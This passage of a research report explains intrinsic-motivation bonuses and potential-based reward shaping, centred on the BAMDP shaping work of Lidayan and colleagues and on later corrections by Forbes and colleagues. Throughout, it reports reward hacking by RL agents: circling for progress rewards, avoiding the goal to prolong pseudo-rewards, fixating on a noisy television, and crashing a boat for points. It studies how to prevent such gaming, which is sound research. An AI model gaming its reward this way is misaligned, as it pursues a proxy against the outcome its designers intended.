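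Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan, Du and colleagues conclude that seeking new states may be more useful early on, and gaining control later. If they are right, the best bonus can change during an agent's life even when the domain stays the same.

### Novelty bonuses for language models

Developers face a similar problem when they train a language model to reason and reward it only for a correct final answer. In *Count Counts*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) add a count-based bonus. Since exact passages of text rarely recur, they estimate counts with random coin flips. Each time the model reaches a state, they draw a random list of +1s and −1s and train a network to predict it. After n visits, the network's best prediction is the average of the n lists, and the squared entries of that average are about 1/n on average. A new state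 therefore scores about 1, and one visited a hundred times scores about 0.01.

They add these scores over a whole response and take the square root. For a response of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) that each score 1, this gives a bonus of about 32. The common alternative, taking the square root for each token and then adding, would give 1,000, which would reward length much more. They also filter the scores. In one illustration, they keep the highest-scoring half of the tokens, then keep only runs of at least three neighbouring tokens, and finally discard irrelevant material, such as computer code when the model has to solve a mathematics problem without tools. They report better results than strong baselines on mathematics and writing database queries.

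The analysis of this method in terms of VOI and VOO is this report's own. Adding a token to a text has a fully predictable result, so nothing here is equivalent to the randomly flickering television. But a model can write endless text that is new and useless, much like a television with infinite channels. The filters use a designer's knowledge of which novelty has no VOI.

*ExTra* (2026) and *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) use a stricter filter and reward novelty only in correct answers. This prevents a model from getting bonuses for novel but nonsensical answers, but it also gives no bonus for failures the model could learn from. Similarly, a bonus only for successful bites would usually give the caterpillar nothing for checking the bush.

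### How much does the sorting explain?

Nobody can check the typology by calculating VOI and VOO for a realistic environment, because both are generally intractable. The first version of *BAMDP Shaping* acknowledges this in its limitations section and can therefore offer only general principles. It adds that anyone who could calculate a perfect bonus could also calculate the Bayes-optimal algorithm and wouldn't need a bonus.

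The sorting therefore rests on judgement, which makes it easy to explain results after the fact by inferring from a bonus's success or failure whether it tracked value. The account is more useful when it includes conditions that a designer can check in advance. For prediction error, Lidayan and colleagues give two that can be judged without calculating VOI: the environment has little randomness, and most of what the agent can learn is relevant to the task.

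A bonus's category can also depend on the domain. Lidayan and colleagues classify prediction error as a value of information signal, but in Breakout it also works as a value of opportunity signal, because it keeps the agent away from the familiar starting position and so keeps the ball in play. With a minus sign, prediction error becomes the surprise penalty for driverless cars. The typology is therefore better understood as classifying what a bonus does in a given domain than as classifying the bonus itself.

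The match with VOI as the paper defines it is also looser than the table suggests. Count-based and prediction-error bonuses are never negative, but VOI is negative after bad news, such as finding the bush empty. In this respect the bonuses are closer to the classical value of information, which is also never negative.

Other researchers have divided the field differently. Lidayan and colleagues report that Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan (2007) distinguished knowledge-based, competence-based and morphological motivation, and assessed how far each leads to exploration and to organized behaviour. Arthur Aubret and colleagues (2023) classified bonuses by the information-theoretic quantities they are based on. Lidayan and colleagues object that this second classification covers only signals of value of information and ignores the prior, so designers can't use it to work out which bonus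 suits a domain.

The closest earlier work is by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009), who defined the best reward as the one that gives an agent the highest expected fitness over a distribution of environments. They concluded that the best intrinsic motivation depends on what those environments have in common and on the agent's properties. Their criterion is easier to test, since a designer can try several rewards on a sample of environments and keep the most successful. The split into VOI and VOO may also explain why that reward succeeded and which changes to the environment would make it fail.

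## How can a pseudo-reward guide learning without being exploited?

A pseudo-reward may fail to track VOI or VOO, so Lidayan and colleagues look for a form that does no lasting harm even when the designer has misjudged what is valuable. They want to rule out reward hacking, by which they mean settling on behaviour that maximises true reward plus pseudo-reward at the expense of the true reward. They build on a theorem that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999.

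### Rewards that cancel out

Fouad Bahrpeyma's August 2026 survey, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces the theorem to a 1998 bicycle experiment. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again on each lap.

Ng and colleagues prevent this by giving each state a potential φ(s), a number that expresses how desirable the state is. The pseudo-reward is the discounted new potential minus the old one:

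F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over three steps, the discounted pseudo-rewards add up to

(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) = γ³φ₃ − φ₀

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potential is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows, and only −φ₀ remains. The agent gets this amount whatever it does, so the pseudo-reward can't change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of shaping reward is safe in every MDP.

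Suppose the cyclist moves from a state with potential 1 to one with potential 2 and back again, with γ = 0.95. It gains 0.9 on the way out and loses 1.05 on the way back, for a discounted total of −0.0975. Standing still for two steps gives the same total, so the cyclist gains nothing by circling.

A pseudo-reward that cancels out can still help because the agent receives it as soon as it makes a good move and loses it later, when it may already have found the true reward. In 2003, Eric Wiewiora proved that a Q-learner that keeps its action values in a table and chooses by comparing them makes the same choices with a potential-based reward as it would without one if its initial estimates were higher by φ. This fits the account of VOO signals as corrections to wrong initial estimates.

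But the cancellation also means that no potential can change the choices of a learner that plans exactly. The certainty-equivalent caterpillar, for example, plans as if its beliefs will never change. If the bush has a potential of 200 and the weed has a potential of 0, moving to the bush now brings a bonus of 190, followed by a penalty of 10 for every step there. After discounting, the penalties add up to 190 and cancel the bonus. If the caterpillar foresees this, it still values moving at 280 and staying at 420, so it stays. (This calculation is the report's own.) Potential-based rewards can therefore help learners that build up their estimates from experience, but not a certainty-equivalent planner.

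### Potentials that depend on the history

A BAMDP potential-based shaping function, or BAMPF, has the same form, but its potential depends on the agent's whole history:

F(hₜ) = γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁)

The potential can now measure what the agent has learned as well as where it is. It might be the number of squares a robot has visited, or the agent's certainty about how its environment works. Lidayan and colleagues point out that an information-gain bonus is already a BAMPF when γ = 1, with the agent's certainty as the potential.

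The paper illustrates the idea with a hundred levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 per pull. The potential is the number of distinct levers the agent has tried. With γ = 0.9 and n levers tried so far, pulling a new lever gives a pseudo-reward of 0.9(n + 1) − n, and repeating one gives 0.9n − n. The figures below are this report's own.

| Levers tried so far | Pseudo-reward for a new lever | Pseudo-reward for a repeat |
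|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| 50 | −4.1 | −5.0 |
| 100 | (none left) | −10.0 |

Pulling a new lever always gives a pseudo-reward 0.9 higher than repeating an old one, even when both are negative. But it also lowers every later pseudo-reward by 0.1, which adds up to 0.9 after discounting, so the agent gains no extra pseudo-reward in the long run. Once the agent has tried every lever, each pull gives the same pseudo-reward of −10, which is no reason to prefer one lever over another.

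Lidayan and colleagues tested this in 32 runs with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. With the BAMPF, the agent tried more levers than it did with random exploration alone, and it still settled on the winning lever. When the agent instead received a bonus for the entropy of its last ten pulls, it kept switching between the winning lever and others. This earned it more total reward, including the bonus, but less true reward.

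### A guarantee for meta-learning

In meta-reinforcement learning, a meta-learner searches for good learning algorithms by repeatedly testing an algorithm in environments drawn from the prior and adjusting it to raise its expected return. Lidayan and colleagues give the pseudo-rewards only to the meta-learner, while the algorithm being tested observes only true rewards.

They prove that a BAMPF preserves Bayes-optimality in every BAMDP, and that no other pseudo-reward does. The first result holds because the cancelling sum changes every algorithm's expected return by the same amount, −φ(h₀). An algorithm that comes within some margin of the best shaped return therefore also comes within the same margin of the best true return.

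The second half of the proof covers any pseudo-reward that isn't a BAMPF. For some action, such a pseudo-reward must be higher or lower than what a potential would give by an amount Δ. The proof constructs an environment in which the true rewards differ by Δ/2 in the opposite direction, so the pseudo-reward reverses the agent's choice. This environment needs no uncertainty. Every pseudo-reward that isn't a BAMPF therefore fails in some environment, though it may be harmless in the ones a designer cares about.

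Lidayan and colleagues tested the first half on slot machines with two arms, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The agent, a small neural network with memory, had ten pulls on each machine to find and use the better arm. The researchers did ten training runs for each condition. Without pseudo-rewards, the meta-learner started with agents that explored too much and improved them only gradually. The researchers therefore made exploring the other arm look less valuable by using the number of pulls of whichever arm paid out first as the potential. With this pseudo-reward, the agents reached low regret sooner and still converged on the optimal strategy.

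When the researchers used the same count directly as a pseudo-reward, the agents stuck to the first arm that paid out and never reached the optimal regret. If an agent picks an arm at random and the first pull pays out, there is a 10% chance that it picked the worse arm. If it did, staying there for the other nine pulls would lose it an expected 7.2 payouts. With the BAMPF, the pseudo-rewards for staying cancel out by the end, so the agent gains nothing from them by sticking to one arm.

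### A guarantee for ordinary learning

More often, a designer trains one agent over many episodes and wants a good fixed policy at the end. The meta-learning theorem isn't enough here, because it concerns whole learning algorithms. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted pseudo-rewards add up to γᴺ times the final potential, minus the initial potential, and a policy may be able to raise the final potential. If the potential were the agent's latest prediction error, the agent could collect extra reward by ending every episode in front of a noisy television.

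Lidayan and colleagues rule this out by requiring the potential to be bounded and never decrease during training. The number of levers tried so far meets both conditions. Such a potential can rise only by a finite amount, so the rise within an episode eventually becomes smaller than any margin ε. From then on, a policy that maximises the shaped return has a true return within ε of the best possible.

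The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes. If a potential can rise from 0 to 100, at most 1,000 episodes can raise it by 0.1 or more, but those episodes could be spread over any length of training. A potential remains safe at any scale, but a larger one may take longer to settle. The theorem describes the policy that would maximise the shaped return, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it.

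The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If lengths vary, a constant positive potential gives the agent a small negative pseudo-reward at every step, and so a reason to end the episode early. With γ = 0.99 and a potential fixed at 10, an episode of 100 steps earns about 2.3 more discounted pseudo-reward than one of 200 steps. Designers have to correct this by adding the pseudo-rewards for the missing steps to the last step of a short episode.

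### Mountain Car

Lidayan and colleagues tested the second guarantee in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car starts in a valley and must first climb one slope to build enough momentum to reach a flag up the other. The agent receives a reward of -1 for every step, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, ten times for each pseudo-reward.

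Rewarding the car's displacement from the bottom of the valley got it further up the slopes early on. But the agent then learned to avoid the flag, since reaching it would have ended the pseudo-rewards. Making displacement the potential of a classic shaping reward stopped this but didn't help the agent learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is because the shaping reward penalises the car whenever it rolls back down, which it must do to gain speed.

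The version that worked used the greatest displacement the car had reached so far in training. This record never falls, even when the car rolls back, and the track's width limits how high it can go. It depends on the history and can't be calculated from the car's current position and velocity. Because the car sometimes set records by luck, the researchers moved the potential only halfway towards a new record at each step. With this BAMPF, the agent learned to reach the flag sooner and did not exploit the pseudo-reward.

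Lidayan and colleagues interpret the record as a signal of VOI because it shows that the agent has learned how to get further uphill. That is plausible, but they specify no prior over environments for Mountain Car, so the experiment can't show how closely the record tracks VOI as they define it.

### Making curiosity safe

A curiosity bonus based on the latest prediction error rises and falls, so it doesn't meet the conditions for ordinary learning. Lidayan and colleagues replace it with two parts. The first is a classic shaping reward that draws the agent towards unfamiliar places. Its potential is a fixed model's error in predicting features of the current state. The second is a BAMPF. Its potential is the best accuracy that a model learning how the environment behaves has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions.

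They tested both versions in a row of eight states, numbered 0 to 7. The agent starts at 0 and gets a true reward only at 7. It can move left, move right or watch television. Watching television in state 1 or 2 sends the agent to one of those two states at random, and it has no effect in the other states. The agent was a Q-learner with episodes of eight steps, and each condition had 20 runs.

The original curiosity bonus is η/2 times the distance between the predicted and actual state. When η was 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch television and collected almost no true reward. At η = 4, watching television gives an average bonus of 1 per step, because the prediction is off by one state half the time.

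With the converted bonus, the agent discovered the true reward sooner than with no pseudo-reward and didn't get stuck. Each part of the bonus also worked on its own. In the first part, the fixed model's error is 0 in state 0, 1 in states 1 to 3, and 3 from state 4 onwards. With γ = 0.95, moving from state 3 to state 4 adds 0.95 × 3 − 1 = 1.85 to the reward, while each step of watching television subtracts 0.05. The second part can't keep adding reward either, because the model's accuracy stops improving.

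However, the researchers chose the fixed model's errors by hand, with the largest in the half of the row that contains the reward. The first part therefore also points the agent towards the goal, which a real measure of novelty might not do. In a larger problem, the models would also need refreshing, or the bonus would stop encouraging anything new. Lidayan and colleagues recommend refreshing them between episodes and leaving the test transitions unchanged long enough for the potential to settle. The other experiments are similarly small, and in each one the researchers understood the problem well enough to pick a suitable potential.

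### What should happen when an episode ends?

In 2024, Grant Forbes and colleagues proposed another way to make intrinsic motivation safe. Their method gives the agent its usual bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all at the last step. It preserves the optimal policies exactly, as long as no bonus depends on later actions. The designer also doesn't have to find a potential that never decreases.

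Lidayan and colleagues object to setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode when the bonus stands for the value of information, because what an agent learned in one episode is still useful in the next. For example, a robot that has discovered a corridor still knows about it after a restart. They do set the potential to zero after the tenth pull in their slot-machine experiment, but this is consistent with their objection because the agent never plays that machine again, so its knowledge of the arms has no further value.

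The subtraction can also become very large in long episodes, because a later deduction has to be larger to make up for discounting. With γ = 0.99, a deduction at the end of a 4,500-step episode is multiplied by around 10¹⁹. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested the subtraction on Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes can last that long. The agent almost immediately learned to stand still and never received any true reward, though each version was run only once.

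Two gentler corrections did better, but neither beat an uncorrected novelty bonus. One subtracted each bonus a step after giving it, and over ten runs it did significantly worse than the uncorrected bonus. The other faded the bonus out by the middle of training and did well at first, but its performance dropped as the bonus approached zero.

Forbes and colleagues conclude that these corrections are unsuitable for long, exploration-heavy tasks, and propose one that depends on the agent's actions. The new correction uses the agent's own estimates of future true reward and bonus. If an action looks worse than the current policy by true reward alone but the bonus would make it look at least as good, the method lowers the bonus just enough to prevent this. If the bonus would make a good action look bad, the method raises the bonus. Over 20 runs per version, every variant beat the earlier corrections.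 A variant that phased in the adjustment gradually also beat the uncorrected bonus by a statistically significant margin. The method's guarantee assumes that training settles on a policy that no small change would clearly improve, and in practice the method relies on estimates that are poor early in training.

Forbes and colleagues did not test a BAMPF, so their results don't show whether one would work in Montezuma's Revenge. The deduction wouldn't explode, though, because a BAMPF with a bounded potential never adds or deducts more than the potential's range allows. But nobody in this exchange has shown that a potential that never decreases can guide an agent through a game that large.

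Bahrpeyma's survey calls the BAMDP account a broad unifying formulation and rates its two guarantees differently. It puts the guarantee for meta-learning in its strongest class, exact preservation of the optimum, along with the 2024 method that subtracts bonuses and the action-dependent method. The guarantee for ordinary learning is two classes lower because it is only approximate and holds only eventually. Bahrpeyma also cautions that such theorems don't settle the behavior of large neural networks in training. For example, many algorithms store and reuse old experience, and if a program updates the potential of the later state in a stored step but not that of the earlier state, the terms no longer cancel.

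### Designing a pseudo-reward

The theory suggests first asking which value the learner misjudges. In the slot-machine experiment, the meta-learner overrated the information from trying another arm, so it needed a signal that discouraged exploring. In Mountain Car, the agent needed encouragement to discover how to climb. A robot that starts out indifferent to a visible goal misjudges the value of opportunity.

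The designer then looks for something measurable that tracks this value in the environments the agent will face. The theorems don't help with this choice. In Mountain Car, for example, current displacement and record displacement both seem reasonable, but only record displacement helped as a potential. Finally, the designer turns the measure into a potential. For meta-learning, any potential on histories will do. For ordinary learning, a measure that only accumulates can be used as the potential once it is bounded, while one that fluctuates must be split, as with curiosity.

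A poor choice at the second step can still hurt learning. Bahrpeyma cites work by Dhawal Gupta and colleagues (2023), who found settings where potential-based shaping substantially impaired performance. The optimal policy stays the same in such cases, but the agent may take much longer to find it.

Lidayan has since co-led work on rewarding information in language models. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) trains models to replace a long interaction history with a short written summary of their beliefs. It rewards each summary for its information content, measured for instance by how well the model can reconstruct the latest observation from it. The paper doesn't link this reward to VOI or VOO.

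### When the true reward is wrong

BAMPFs protect the true reward as the designer wrote it, even if it doesn't express what people want. In the boat race where the agent crashed repeatedly to collect points, a designer who used finishing first as the true reward could safely add a BAMPF based on points. But if the designer had made points the true reward, crashing for points would be the optimal policy, and a BAMPF would preserve that policy and might even help the agent find it sooner.
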